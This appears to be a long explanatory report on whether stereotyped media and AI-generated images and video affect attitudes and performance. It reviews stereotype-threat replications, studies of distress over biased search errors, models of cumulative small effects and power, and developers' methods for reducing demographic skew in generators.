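The closest evidence on repetition comes from other experiments by Glickman and Sharot. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and after each judgement they saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad". Over 300 trials, the share of groups that participants judged to be sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from 51% to 61%. The share did not rise significantly when participants saw other people's answers instead.

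So a biased source's influence can grow within one session. But unlike a feed, the AI commented on every judgement, and the faces were ambiguous enough that participants had reason to want help. The label also mattered, as participants' share of "sad" judgements reached only 55% when they believed that the AI's answers came from a person. People may give an AI extra weight when it offers an answer but not when it supplies a picture, which would explain why AlDahoul and colleagues found no label effect in their experiments.

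Survey data can't establish whether using image generators has long-term effects on sexism. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often scored higher on measures of sexism, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 in the second study. They see this as a hint of long-term effects but say the evidence is only correlational. Men scored higher on sexism than women did, so if men use generators more, that alone would create a correlation.

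A trial of repeated exposure is now easy to set up, because a generator can make two versions of the same clip that differ only in who plays the doctor. Participants could watch a short feed every day for a month, with one group seeing a skewed cast and the other a balanced one, and answer questions some weeks after the last clip. If the skewed cast matched what popular generators already produce, participants would see nothing worse than they could find online.

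Reliably detecting an effect of d = 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group. Also measuring everyone beforehand could reduce that to about 800 if the first and last scores correlated at 0.7, which is plausible for a good questionnaire. IAT scores are much less stable, so measuring them beforehand would reduce the number needed by only about 100 per group.

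## What do stereotyped portrayals do to the people they depict?

Most of the experiments described so far measured what viewers think of other people, but other research looks at members of the group shown. Psychologists have argued that negative stereotypes make people perform worse at whatever their group is supposed to be bad at. A simpler claim is that it hurts people to see their own group demeaned.

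### How stereotype threat is supposed to work

Stereotype threat is the worry that one will confirm a negative stereotype about one's group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the idea in 1995. They found that Black American students, but not White students, did worse on a test when they believed it measured intellectual ability, after adjustment for their scores on an earlier admissions exam (recounted in Schreier, 2025, *A Multiverse Meta-Analysis of Stereotype Threat for Women*). Other researchers soon reported the same pattern for women and mathematics.

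Suppose a woman who cares about maths sits a hard maths test, knowing that many people think women are bad at maths. She becomes stressed and tries to suppress the worry. This uses up working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information, which she needs for the test. She doesn't have to believe the stereotype for this to happen. Over time, she may also lose interest in maths to avoid the discomfort. Researchers call this disidentification. When critics of default output worry about a girl who never sees a female engineer, the harm they fear is closer to disidentification than to a poor test score.

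### Experiments with advertisements, films and news

*Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups* (Appel and Weber, 2017) pools 33 experiments that used media to induce stereotype threat. In several of them, Davies and colleagues showed students television commercials, some of which contained gender stereotypes. Women who saw the stereotyped commercials then did worse on a maths test, or were less interested in leading a group, than women in the control condition. Men were not affected in the same way.

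Across all 33 experiments, stereotyped material lowered the performance or interest of members of the stereotyped group by d = 0.38 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.50). The effect was 0.26 on performance and 0.53 on identification with a subject or career. People outside the group did slightly better after seeing the same material (d = 0.17), but the difference was not significant. Appel and Weber argue that this contrast rules out simple priming, which should affect everyone who sees the stereotype.

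They also found larger effects in smaller experiments, a sign of publication bias. A standard correction lowered the interval to between 0.19 and 0.36, and they concluded that bias was unlikely to explain the whole effect. The individual results they list are less reassuring. The table groups these results by the number of participants from the stereotyped group and weights the averages by sample size.

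| Participants | Experiments | Average reduction (d) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.91 lower |
| 40 to 100 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.99 lower to 0.28 higher |
| More than 100 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 lower to 0.14 higher |

In an experiment with 32 people in two equal groups, an effect must be at least about 0.72 to reach statistical significance. All seven of the smallest experiments reported effects close to that size. The average effect in the five largest is not clearly different from zero.

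The results on career interest have the same weakness. In the largest of those experiments, researchers gave 109 women articles about entrepreneurship and found no effect on their intention to start a business (d = 0.02 higher). That figure combines a blatant and a subtle version of the stereotype, which may have had opposite effects. In a study more relevant to the worry about girls and engineering, 60 elementary school girls watched television clips, and those who saw stereotyped clips were less interested in science and technology careers (d = 0.50). With so few girls, the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a full standard deviation.

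Appel and Weber give another reason for caution. In the classic experiments, the threat came from the person giving the test. The makers of a comedy or an advertisement have nothing to do with the test, so viewers may find it easier to set aside what they saw.

### Large replications

The strongest evidence on test performance comes from a registered replication of a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens. In the original, as summarised in *Johns, Schmader, & Martens, 2005*, researchers gave students difficult maths problems, describing them to some as a problem-solving exercise and to others as a maths test. A third group was told it was a maths test but also got a short explanation of stereotype threat. Women under threat scored 0.82 standard deviations lower, but the analysis included only 45 women and the interval ran from 0.18 to 1.45.

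*Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment eight times with 1,502 participants. Among the 822 women, those under stereotype threat scored 0.006 standard deviations lower than the others, with an interval from 0.15 lower to 0.14 higher. Women scored lower than men overall (d = 0.37), but the threat did not detectably change that gap.

That count comes from the 2024 preprint. *СТЕРЕОТИПЫ НЕ ВЛИЯЮТ НА ЖЕНСКУЮ УСПЕШНОСТЬ В МАТЕМАТИКЕ*, an unsigned Russian commentary, quotes a later manuscript with nine replications, 1,709 participants and the same conclusion. According to the commentary, Toni Schmader, one of the original researchers, supplied the materials and advised on the design. The replication team wrote new maths tests because they weren't sure the American questions would work in Europe, and they concede the tests may have been too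 easy to produce a threat effect. But many participants didn't finish, so the tests can't have been easy for everyone.

Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, ran a similar test in Dutch schools with 2,064 pupils, most of them 13 or 14 years old. Some pupils read that boys and girls had performed differently on the test in the past, and others read that they had performed equally well. To make an effect more likely, the researchers chose average to high-achieving classes, tested boys and girls together and deducted marks for wrong answers. They found no effect on girls' scores, whether the questions were easy or hard, even among girls who cared more about maths, identified more strongly with their gender or were more anxious about maths.

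The researchers had planned to include at least 946 girls so that they could detect an effect of 0.30 even if pupils in the same class had similar scores. Because they assigned pupils to conditions individually within each class, the study could probably detect an effect of about 0.2. About 83% of the schools they contacted declined to take part, so the sample may not be typical. The threatening text also didn't say which sex had done better, so a girl who assumed that girls had outperformed boys would have had no reason to feel threatened.

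Some replications outside mathematics have also failed. *Does Stereotype Threat Contribute to the Political Knowledge Gender Gap* describes a preregistered replication in which men again scored higher than women on political knowledge, but stereotype threat did not explain the gap.

In these replications, participants read or heard about the test's purpose just before taking it. None of the replications tested media, but this threat is more direct than a stereotyped clip watched the night before an exam. If it doesn't lower women's scores, the clip probably won't either.

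### Have stereotypes about women and maths weakened?

Mary Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, responded to the critics in early 2026 with *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have improved, partly because schools and families took the research seriously, so an experimental manipulation from the 1990s might have little effect on women today. She cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's maths scores has shrunk over time, while the effect of stereotypes about Black people's intelligence has not.

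The decline itself is well supported. Schreier's meta-analysis of 92 studies with 11,608 women found an average reduction of only 0.18. Earlier studies showed larger effects, while more recent ones showed none or even improvements. But sample sizes and research practices changed over the same period. If early studies were small and journals preferred positive results, published effects would have shrunk even with no change in the stereotype's strength.

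Older research can help tell these explanations apart. If the stereotype used to be strong enough to lower scores, large or well-designed studies from that time should have found an effect, but most didn't. Stoet and Geary (2012) set aside experiments that had adjusted scores for earlier maths results and found that only 30% of the remaining attempts replicated the original result for women. Replication Index's *Hidden figures replication failures in the stereotype threat literature* (2017) describes large studies by Stricker and Ward, published in 1998 and 2004, that asked people about their gender or ethnicity either before or after a real test. The timing had no meaningful effect on scores. Being asked to tick a box is a weak threat, but Steele and Aronson had reported that it was enough to lower scores.

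Awareness of the stereotype hasn't disappeared either. Schreier cites large international studies in which most women recognised the association between men and science. This doesn't completely refute Murphy, because a woman can know about a stereotype without expecting the people around her to believe it.

Murphy also says that threat lowers scores only when the stereotype is on people's minds, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. Existing evidence gives little support to the last two conditions. Difficulty made no difference in the Dutch schools and explained little of the variation between studies in Schreier's meta-analysis. Dolan (2019), in *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*, reports on an analysis that found smaller effects under conditions resembling real high-stakes exams. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*,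 a commentary on the registered replication, argues that the theory must specify in advance when threat should impair performance. Otherwise, researchers can explain any failed replication by saying the conditions weren't right.

The claim about race is harder to judge. Appel and Weber's collection of media experiments includes one with 204 Latino students in the US and another with 90 African Americans. Both showed participants video clips and found effects within 0.02 of zero, but even combined, the two experiments are too small to rule out an effect of about 0.2. Murphy says a test of stereotype threat among Black students, which may be the largest, is under way.

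Murphy's last argument is that stereotype threat is the worry itself, not poor performance, and that a worried person may do badly, do well or drop the subject. She cites a 2026 paper she co-wrote, which found in nine studies with more than 8,500 participants that many kinds of people, from religious minorities to people judged for their weight, worry about how others see their group. Inzlicht (2026), in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now*, objects that the theory became famous as an explanation for gaps in test scores but is now about how people feel in uncomfortable situations. Inzlicht, who once researched stereotype threat, agrees that those feelings are important.

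In the comments on Murphy's article, a researcher who helped develop the theory replies that it was originally about Black students' achievement in school and dropping out, and that Steele set it out in a 1992 magazine article. That claim about long-term effects is more relevant to repeated exposure to media. But an experiment with a single test can't assess it, and many other things can make a student leave school.

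The evidence that stereotyped video lowers test scores is poor. It is still unclear whether it discourages people from a subject or career, because the experiments that found this effect were small and no replication of comparable size has tested it.

### Attitudes to one's own group

Stereotype threat can affect people who don't accept the stereotype. Cultivation theory suggests that years of exposure can also harm people by leading them to believe what the media show about their own group, and perhaps about themselves. Appel and Weber point out that research on media stereotypes has concentrated on viewers outside the group depicted, such as white Americans watching Black characters.

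The experiment with a violent game clip found no significant effect among its Black viewers, but with only 53 of them, it would usually have missed any effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. The result is therefore almost no evidence that people are unaffected by stereotypes about themselves.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which gender-biased image search results reduced people's sense that they belonged in an occupation. A woman can feel less welcome in engineering without thinking less of women, so a questionnaire about attitudes to women would miss this effect. That feeling could still affect which course she applies for.

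### Which machine errors do people call stereotyped?

Wang and colleagues' experiments provide the most direct evidence on distress. They studied software that searches a phone's photographs for objects. If a search for "oven" returns a photograph of a woman with no oven in it, the researchers call the error stereotype-reinforcing. The same mistake with a photograph of a man is stereotype-violating, and wrongly finding a bowl in a photograph of a woman is neutral.

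To choose the objects, the researchers asked 80 Americans which of 80 common items people stereotypically associate with men or women. Only 13 items were called stereotyped by a majority of the people asked about them. Respondents said that handbags, hair dryers and wine glasses were associated with women, and ties, trucks and motorcycles with men. No one called 18 of the items, including carrots and traffic lights, stereotyped.

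The answers contradicted some assumptions in earlier research on bias. Computer scientists had treated it as stereotyping when software associated keyboards with men, but no participant saw it that way. Only one of 22 people thought knives were stereotypically female. Auditors who rely on their own intuition may therefore spend effort on associations that hardly anyone else notices.

However, between 11 and 30 people judged each item, so the majority threshold is rough. Ovens, one of the main examples in the later experiments, passed with 12 votes out of 23 and could easily have failed with a different group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can also hide a stereotype that matters a great deal to a minority.

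### Distress without a change of mind

For their main test of pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to see a page of search results whose errors reinforced stereotypes, violated them or were neutral. Participants imagined that the page came from their own photo album, looked for a picture and described the results in a few sentences. They then tagged and captioned other images, a task many of them did for a living, and answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes. If stereotyped results had influenced their captions, the captions could have passed that bias on to future AI systems.

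After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found none of the significant differences they had predicted. With about 200 people per condition, each comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an effect of 0.1. The researchers think any effects are probably too gradual and diffuse to detect this way. That is possible, but their result fits equally well with no effect.

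Distress was much easier to find. The researchers asked another 100 people to rate how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. In a larger study, 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving a wider range of objects. The table shows how many points worse participants rated stereotype-reinforcing errors than the alternative. A minus sign means they rated the alternative worse.

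| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| With neutral errors (100 people) | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| With stereotype-violating errors (100 people) | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| With neutral errors (300 people) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| With stereotype-violating errors (300 people) | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently found errors that reinforced stereotypes more harmful than neutral errors. The difference was about a point at most, which suggests irritation more than serious suffering.

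The contrast between clear distress and unchanged beliefs is partly due to how the studies were designed. Each person in the distress studies rated several kinds of error, which makes small differences much easier to detect than comparing separate groups does. The questions also drew attention to the errors and asked directly about harm, so some participants may have given the answer that seemed expected. Asking the 600 randomly assigned participants how upset they felt would have been a fairer comparison, and would have shown whether people who simply come across a skewed page are bothered by it. Wang and colleagues liken answering their distress questions to reading about such errors in the news, which differs from scrolling past them.

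We can also learn little from these results about how it feels to see a deliberately demeaning video. A mislabelled oven is trivial and has no malicious author, while a racist clip is an insult from a person, and the comments underneath may show thousands of other people enjoying it. Such clips probably cause more distress than a search error, but we can't tell from these studies how much more. The studies didn't test stereotypes about race, and most participants were white.

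### When counter-stereotypic images upset people

In the study with 300 people, men were more upset by errors that violated stereotypes than by those that reinforced them. To explore why, Wang and colleagues separated objects people wear, such as lipstick and football helmets, from other objects, such as trucks and wine glasses.

Clothing and cosmetics accounted for the whole difference. For other objects, men rated stereotype-violating and stereotype-reinforcing errors about equally, and women rated the reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse. For clothing and cosmetics, the published coefficients imply that men rated the violating errors nearly a full point worse than the reinforcing ones, and women rated them about 0.2 points worse. This analysis was exploratory and needs replication, but the gap among men is nearly as large as the largest one in the table.

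A developer who treated reported distress as the only measure of harm would therefore have to work hard to avoid associating men with lipstick. Wang and colleagues reject that conclusion. They suggest that the men's reaction may come from anxiety about their masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that developers should give such distress less weight, so they say harm cannot be the sole guide to reducing bias.

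But the men were not asked why they were upset. Some may have felt mocked by the software, as a woman might feel mocked by the oven. Discounting their distress as prejudice requires evidence that they were prejudiced and a moral judgement that distress of this kind should count for less.

The same difficulty would arise with counter-stereotypic video. If viewers complain about a clip of a man wearing make-up, a developer can't tell from the number and strength of the complaints whether the clip demeaned anyone. Wang and colleagues recommend asking who is upset by which errors, and why. Finding out why requires viewers' explanations, because two viewers can give the same distress score for opposite reasons.

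## How can small effects be turned into an estimate of harm at scale?

Experiments on stereotyped images and clips mostly find small effects or none. But a small effect could still do a lot of harm if millions of people see such clips every week for years. A rough estimate multiplies five quantities:

total shift in attitudes = people who see the clips × clips per week × effect per clip × persistence × additional share

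Persistence converts one week's effect into a long-run effect. The additional share is the fraction of stereotyped exposure that people would not otherwise have got from human-made media. Multiplying the last four quantities gives the average viewer's long-run shift, in standard deviations.

In a hypothetical example, ten million people each see ten stereotyped synthetic clips a week, and each clip raises prejudice by 0.001 standard deviations. If persistence multiplies the weekly effect by 10 and half the exposure is additional, the average shift is 10 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.05 standard deviations.

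Nobody has measured these inputs for stereotyped synthetic video, and modest changes to them greatly alter the estimate. With two clips a week, an effect of 0.0005 per clip, a persistence multiplier of 2 and an additional share of one fifth, the average shift is 0.0004. With 50 clips a week, an effect of 0.002 per clip, a multiplier of 20 and an additional share of one half, it is 1.0, or 2,500 times as large. The higher figure is hard to believe because it is more than four times the gap that cultivation research finds between heavier and lighter television viewers, but there is no similar check on the lower one.

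### Why persistence matters most

Suppose each week's clips add e to a viewer's prejudice, and the viewer retains a fraction p of any earlier shift from one week to the next. The shift is e after one week, e + pe after two, and e + pe + p²e after three. If p is below 1, the sum approaches a limit:

long-run shift = e / (1 − p)

The table uses a weekly effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

| Retained each week (p) | Left of one week's effect after four weeks | Long-run shift | Weeks to reach 90% of it |
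|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.05 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.20 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 1.00 | 230 |

Doubling the number of clips or the effect of each one doubles the estimate, but raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies it by ten, and raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by another five. An error in p that would seem trivial in a research paper can therefore change the estimate more than any plausible error in view counts.

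Most experiments end too soon to measure p. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviews ten years of experiments published in *PNAS* that showed people some material and then recorded their opinions or decisions. The median exposure lasted 101 seconds. Many found strong effects, but such short exposures cannot show what months or years of viewing would do.

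The few longer follow-ups gave conflicting results. The procedures that Lai and colleagues tested had no reliable effect on IAT scores a few days later, which suggests a p near 0. In *A video intervention reduces racial bias in a representative sample*, the effect of a video designed to reduce bias had not significantly faded after two weeks, which suggests a p near 1. However, that follow-up included only 97 people, too few to reliably detect a change of a quarter of a standard deviation, so some of the effect may have faded unnoticed.

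*Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* followed students for a year after their university assigned them *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a critique of the American food system. By the end of the year, their overall attitudes no longer differed significantly from those of other students, but they were still more opposed to farm subsidies and more likely to think the food supply was getting worse. If half of an effect remains after a year, p is about 0.987 and the multiplier is about 75. But a book takes hours to read and makes an argument, so its effects may last much longer than those of a six-second clip.

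The value of p probably also depends on the kind of effect. According to *Immediate and Persisting Effects of Controversial Media Information on Young People’s Judgement*, priming often fades quickly, while framing, which affects how people interpret an issue, may last longer. p should be low if a clip merely reminds viewers of a stereotype they already know, but it could be much higher if the clip teaches them something about an unfamiliar group.

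Part of an effect can also fade faster than the rest. Suppose a week's viewing produces an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, 90% of which disappears within a day, and viewers retain 95% of the remainder each week. The long-run shift is then about 0.02 standard deviations, rather than the 0.20 expected if viewers retained 95% of the whole effect each week. Two days after one week's viewing, only about 0.001 standard deviations would remain, which no realistic experiment could detect.

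### From an average shift to a number of people

A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is too small to notice in any one person, but it changes how many people hold extreme views. If prejudice follows a bell curve, 2.28% of people score more than two standard deviations above the average. Moving everyone up by 0.05 standard deviations raises that share to 2.56%, which is about 28,000 more people in a population of ten million.

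The 28,000 people were already at least 1.95 standard deviations above the average and moved no further than anyone else, so it would be wrong to say that the clips had turned them into extremists. The number matters only if people behave differently once they pass the line, for instance by starting to harass others. If the risk of harassment rises gradually with prejudice, the line is arbitrary and the extra harm is spread across many more people.

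The calculation also assumes that everyone shifts equally. Suppose instead that one viewer in twenty shifts by a full standard deviation and the rest don't change. The average shift is still 0.05 standard deviations, but about 68,000 more people in ten million now pass the line. The natural experiments suggest that hostile media do the most harm where prejudice is already common, so an uneven effect is quite likely, and it would not show up in an experiment that reports only an average.

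### How the true figure could be zero

The estimate is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. For example, the additional share is zero if synthetic clips only replace human-made ones that are equally stereotyped.

Limited evidence suggests that users' choices depend partly on what generators offer. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, in which people made fewer biased choices when there was less stereotyped AI content to choose from. So some people who pick a stereotyped image would have accepted a different one. But the experiments studied people choosing content, so they do not show what an audience would otherwise have watched.

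A clip that has an effect in a laboratory could have none in ordinary viewing, or none on viewers who have already absorbed the stereotype. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues give an example of an effect levelling off, from a 1969 street experiment by Stanley Milgram and colleagues in which a group of actors stared up at an empty sky. Larger groups got more passers-by to look up, but adding actors beyond five made little difference.

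Habituation could have a similar result. If each week's clips have less effect than the last, eventually approaching none, and the earlier effects also fade, prejudice would rise for a while and then return to where it started. Researchers running a one-month trial might see the rise and mistake it for the start of a lasting change.

Viewers may also react against a clip they find offensive or manipulative. Even a lasting shift in scores does no harm to the people depicted if it never affects how anyone treats them. This is a real possibility for IAT scores in particular, because Forscher and colleagues found that changes in implicit measures did not explain changes in behaviour.

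### What a null result rules out

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For a comparison of two equal groups, 80% power requires roughly:

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Sim and colleagues aimed for 176 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.30. They found that stereotyped images did not increase IAT bias, but the 95% interval extends to an increase of 0.16. For the milder set of images it extends only to 0.09, mainly because bias in that group happened to be further below the comparison group's, not because the study was more precise. These results are good evidence against a large immediate effect, but they can't exclude one of 0.05.

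To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to decide before running the study what the smallest effect that would justify action is. This is called the smallest effect of interest, and it sets a limit in each direction. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects at or beyond those limits. In the usual version, the effect counts as too small to matter if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them.

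Under this approach, a result can be inconclusive. Sim and colleagues' published figures imply a 90% interval from 0.13 more bias to 0.23 less. This rules out an increase of 0.2 but not one of 0.1, so the result is inconclusive if the smallest harmful effect of interest is 0.1, even though the ordinary significance test found no significant effect. Someone worried only about harm needs to test only the limit for increased bias, since a large reduction would be welcome.

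In Guilbeault and colleagues' image search experiment, participants who read text descriptions of occupations gave almost the same gender ratings as the control group, with a difference of 0.001. But the equivalence test could only rule out differences of 0.11 or more, so text could still have had an effect as large as the 0.06 found for images. On the IAT, the image and text groups did not differ significantly, but the test could not rule out a difference smaller than 0.14. This result therefore does not show that images and text had the same effect on IAT scores.

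The smallest effect of interest for a single exposure also depends on persistence. If a long-run shift of 0.05 would justify action and p is 0.9, a weekly effect of 0.005 is enough. Müller and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 was reasonable for deciding whether one news article matters, but it is 20 times this weekly effect. A threshold of 0.1 may be about right if p is close to 0.

### The dispute over small effects

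Psychologists disagree about how seriously to take effects this small. The classic argument for taking them seriously is about baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much a batter's skill affects whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat. Major league batters succeed about 27% of the time, and their true averages vary with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The share of the variation that skill explains is therefore:

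0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) = 0.003, or about a third of 1%

When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess how much of the variation in a single turn at bat is explained by skill, the median answer was 25%. Their intuition was reasonable for a whole season, because luck averages out over hundreds of turns while skill stays the same. On Abelson's figures, skill would explain about 64% of the variation in batting averages over 550 turns. Abelson suggests that the persuasive effects of advertising may also be cumulative.

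Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, apply the argument to psychology in general. They consider a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.1) very small for a single event but "potentially consequential in the not-very long run". For example, a friendly student with 20 social encounters a day has 550 in less than a month, so a slight advantage in each could soon make her popular.

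They also object to squaring correlations to judge their importance. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps any coin that lands heads. The payoff correlates with the nickel at 0.45 and with the dime at 0.89, which correctly implies that the dime matters twice as much. Squaring gives 20% and 80%, as if the dime were worth four nickels. By this argument, calling a correlation of 0.10 "1% of the variation" understates its importance.

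In *Small Effects*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argue that most psychological phenomena have many causes, each with a small effect, much as complex traits in genetics depend on a great many genes. Researchers who demand large effects will therefore reward exaggerated findings and overlook real ones.

In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) reply that anyone who says an effect accumulates should provide evidence, or at least an argument that evidence could refute. Götz and colleagues had cited IAT research as an example of accumulation. According to Primbs and colleagues, IAT researchers have neither shown that effects accumulate nor specified how they would.

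Their reply also raises the measurement problem that, in large datasets, almost everything correlates slightly with everything else. One estimate puts this background correlation as high as r = 0.10 in some fields. The average correlation in cultivation research is 0.107, barely above that.

Anvari and colleagues are concerned that, of the first 48 papers to cite Götz and colleagues, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered any reason why the effect might not matter. They want researchers to list the mechanisms that would amplify an effect outside the laboratory and those that would counteract it. Stereotypes provide examples of both. A person may start to behave as others expect, and will probably meet many people with the same expectation, so an experiment with one such encounter could understate the effect. But people also often make an effort to disprove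 stereotypes about themselves.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Abelson's argument applies only to effects that researchers have shown to be above zero and that have substantial potential to accumulate. Funder and Ozer discuss habituation and accept that some effects never build up. The critics have the better case on stereotyped media for now, because the argument for large cumulative harm depends on a value of p that nobody has measured.

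Baseball is also a poor model of attitude change. Hits add up because the scoreboard records them, even though the batter's skill doesn't grow with each turn at bat. For prejudice to build up in the same way, the viewer's memory would have to retain the effect of each exposure.

However, consequences can accumulate even when changes in attitude don't. Funder and Ozer imagine a woman who hates her job and is slightly more likely to snap at her spouse when she comes home. She recovers by morning, but two years of extra arguments may damage the marriage. Similarly, a clip might affect each manager who sees it for only an hour, but a job applicant who meets many of them during that hour could lose several opportunities.

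A small effect can matter when it reaches many people, even if it doesn't accumulate over time. Funder and Ozer give the example of a political consultant choosing between two advertisements that 30 million people will see, where a slight difference in persuasiveness is clearly worth having. The effect only has to last until election day, but it has to be real, because multiplying by 30 million enlarges a small experimental error as much as a small effect.

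Primbs and colleagues doubt that small averages usually hide large effects on a few people. Their analogy is bulletproof vests, which make a huge difference to people who get shot but hardly change the average person's risk of death. They say psychologists rarely study samples in which most people could not benefit from the treatment. That may be true of trials of therapy for depression, but it is less convincing for media. A sample of the general public could easily include only a few people whom a hostile clip would push towards violence.

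A longer trial could test directly whether the effects accumulate. If clips add 0.01 standard deviations a week and p is 0.9, the shift after 12 weeks is 0.072, and a trial with about 3,050 people per group would have 80% power to detect it. If p is 0.5, the shift is only 0.02, and a trial of that size would usually miss it. Testing participants again a month or two after the clips stop would show how much of any shift remains.

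## What do the available mitigations achieve, and what do they cost?

Developers and platforms can change a generator's output by retraining it, rewriting prompts or refusing requests. They can also limit distribution to reduce exposure, and platforms use labels to keep viewers from believing that synthetic footage is real. Most published tests of these mitigations only count who appears in the clips before and after a change, without measuring whether the change helped anyone.

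### Training data and preference tuning

Developers can try to reduce a generator's skew by improving its training data. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes removing near-duplicate videos, writing synthetic captions to widen the range of concepts in the data, and reviewing how the data represent people. The *Veo 3 Model Card* reports that the finished model still appeared to favour lighter skin when the prompt didn't mention race, though the skew might have been worse without these measures.

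Balanced training data may not be enough to produce balanced images. AlDahoul and colleagues compared the output of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with 88,714 faces from its training data. Men and women were equally common among those faces, but 65% of the people SDXL drew for "a photo of a person" were men. But the researchers had selected the faces with keywords that included "man" and "woman", so the even split may not hold for the training images that shaped how SDXL draws "a person".

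Preference tuning can increase a skew, but Cai and colleagues also used it to reduce one. They assembled 2.94 million pairs of images that showed the same activity and ethnicity but different genders, and always marked the image of the woman as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to tune a video generator. Men's share of the people in its clips fell from about 90% to 65%. When they reversed the labels to prefer the images of men, men's share rose to 98%.

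Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to leave the generator's existing skew in place. The right correction therefore depends on the generator's initial skew, and developers would have to recalibrate it for each new generator. The correction was also uneven. Men still made up about 70% of the Black people shown, but only 55% of the East Asian people.

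Reducing one skew can make another worse. When the researchers tuned the same generator with an existing reward model that also favoured women, men's share fell to about 61%, but a score for ethnic diversity fell by about a third.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen mix

AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of SDXL, called SDXL-Inc, that lets its operator choose the mix of races and genders in its images. For each of 12 combinations of race and gender, such as Indian women, they had SDXL generate pictures of people in 21 professions, and they kept another 11 professions for testing. They then fine-tuned SDXL separately on each of the 12 collections, training a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. For each new image, SDXL-Inc picks one of the 12 resulting sets of parameters at random, with probabilities that match the chosen mix.

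The researchers tested SDXL-Inc with equal shares as the target. Across eight professions and eight other descriptions, the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7. The method also worked for descriptions not used in the fine-tuning, such as "intelligent" and "criminal".

SDXL-Inc hits its target because a random draw determines which group appears, without requiring the generator to assess fairness. But the draw doesn't depend on the prompt's meaning, so "a medieval pope" would be treated just like "a pilot" unless the developer added a rule for exceptions.

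Pictures with an even mix of people can still be stereotyped. SDXL-Inc was fine-tuned on pictures from SDXL itself, which showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothing, so it could show more Middle Eastern men without showing them any differently. AlDahoul and colleagues addressed this in a second model, fine-tuned on real photographs from Flickr. The average similarity between generated pictures of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41, where 1 is the maximum. They addressed the two problems in separate models, so it is unclear how well one model could do both.

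### Steering a video generator

Zhong and colleagues tested mitigations on the video generator Open-Sora in January 2026. They traced much of its gender skew to the text encoder, which turns a prompt into an embedding. The encoder places "A nurse is working" closer to "A female nurse is working" than to the male version, even though the prompt doesn't mention gender.

FairT2V encodes the original prompt and its two gendered versions, checks which gendered version is closer to the original, and shifts the original embedding towards the other one. It uses the shifted embedding only in the early steps of generation, when the person's identity takes shape, then returns to the original embedding to keep the clip smooth. The researchers compared this with a simpler method that adds "male person" or "female person" to each prompt at random.

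People labeled the gender shown in 60 clips per occupation made with each method. The table converts the published scores into the approximate share of the more common gender.

| Occupation | Unmodified | Words added to the prompt | FairT2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 58% | 79% |
| Doctor | 96% | 50% | 68% |
| Nurse | 99% | 61% | 71% |
| Teacher | 63% | 56% | 62% |

Adding words to the prompt worked best. With only 60 clips, none of its four results can be distinguished from an exact balance. FairT2V removed much of the skew but left the CEOs far from balanced.

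Zhong and colleagues prefer FairT2V because adding words lowered video quality. By one measure, clips of nurses made with the added words were 51% farther from a reference set than clips made with FairT2V. They give no distance for the unmodified generator, which suggests that its clips were the reference set. If so, replacing female nurses with male ones would itself count as lost quality. But some of the loss is probably real, because clips made with the added words also scored below the unmodified ones on a separate quality measure for three of the four occupations, and the 24 people who ranked the clips put FairT2V first most often.

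The results for teachers show how hard it is to reduce a small skew. According to the AI labels, FairT2V raised the share of the more common gender from about 62% to 70%, but the human labels showed almost no change. Labelling errors of that size can hide an effect or create a false one when the clips are nearly balanced, though they hardly matter when every CEO in the clips is a man.

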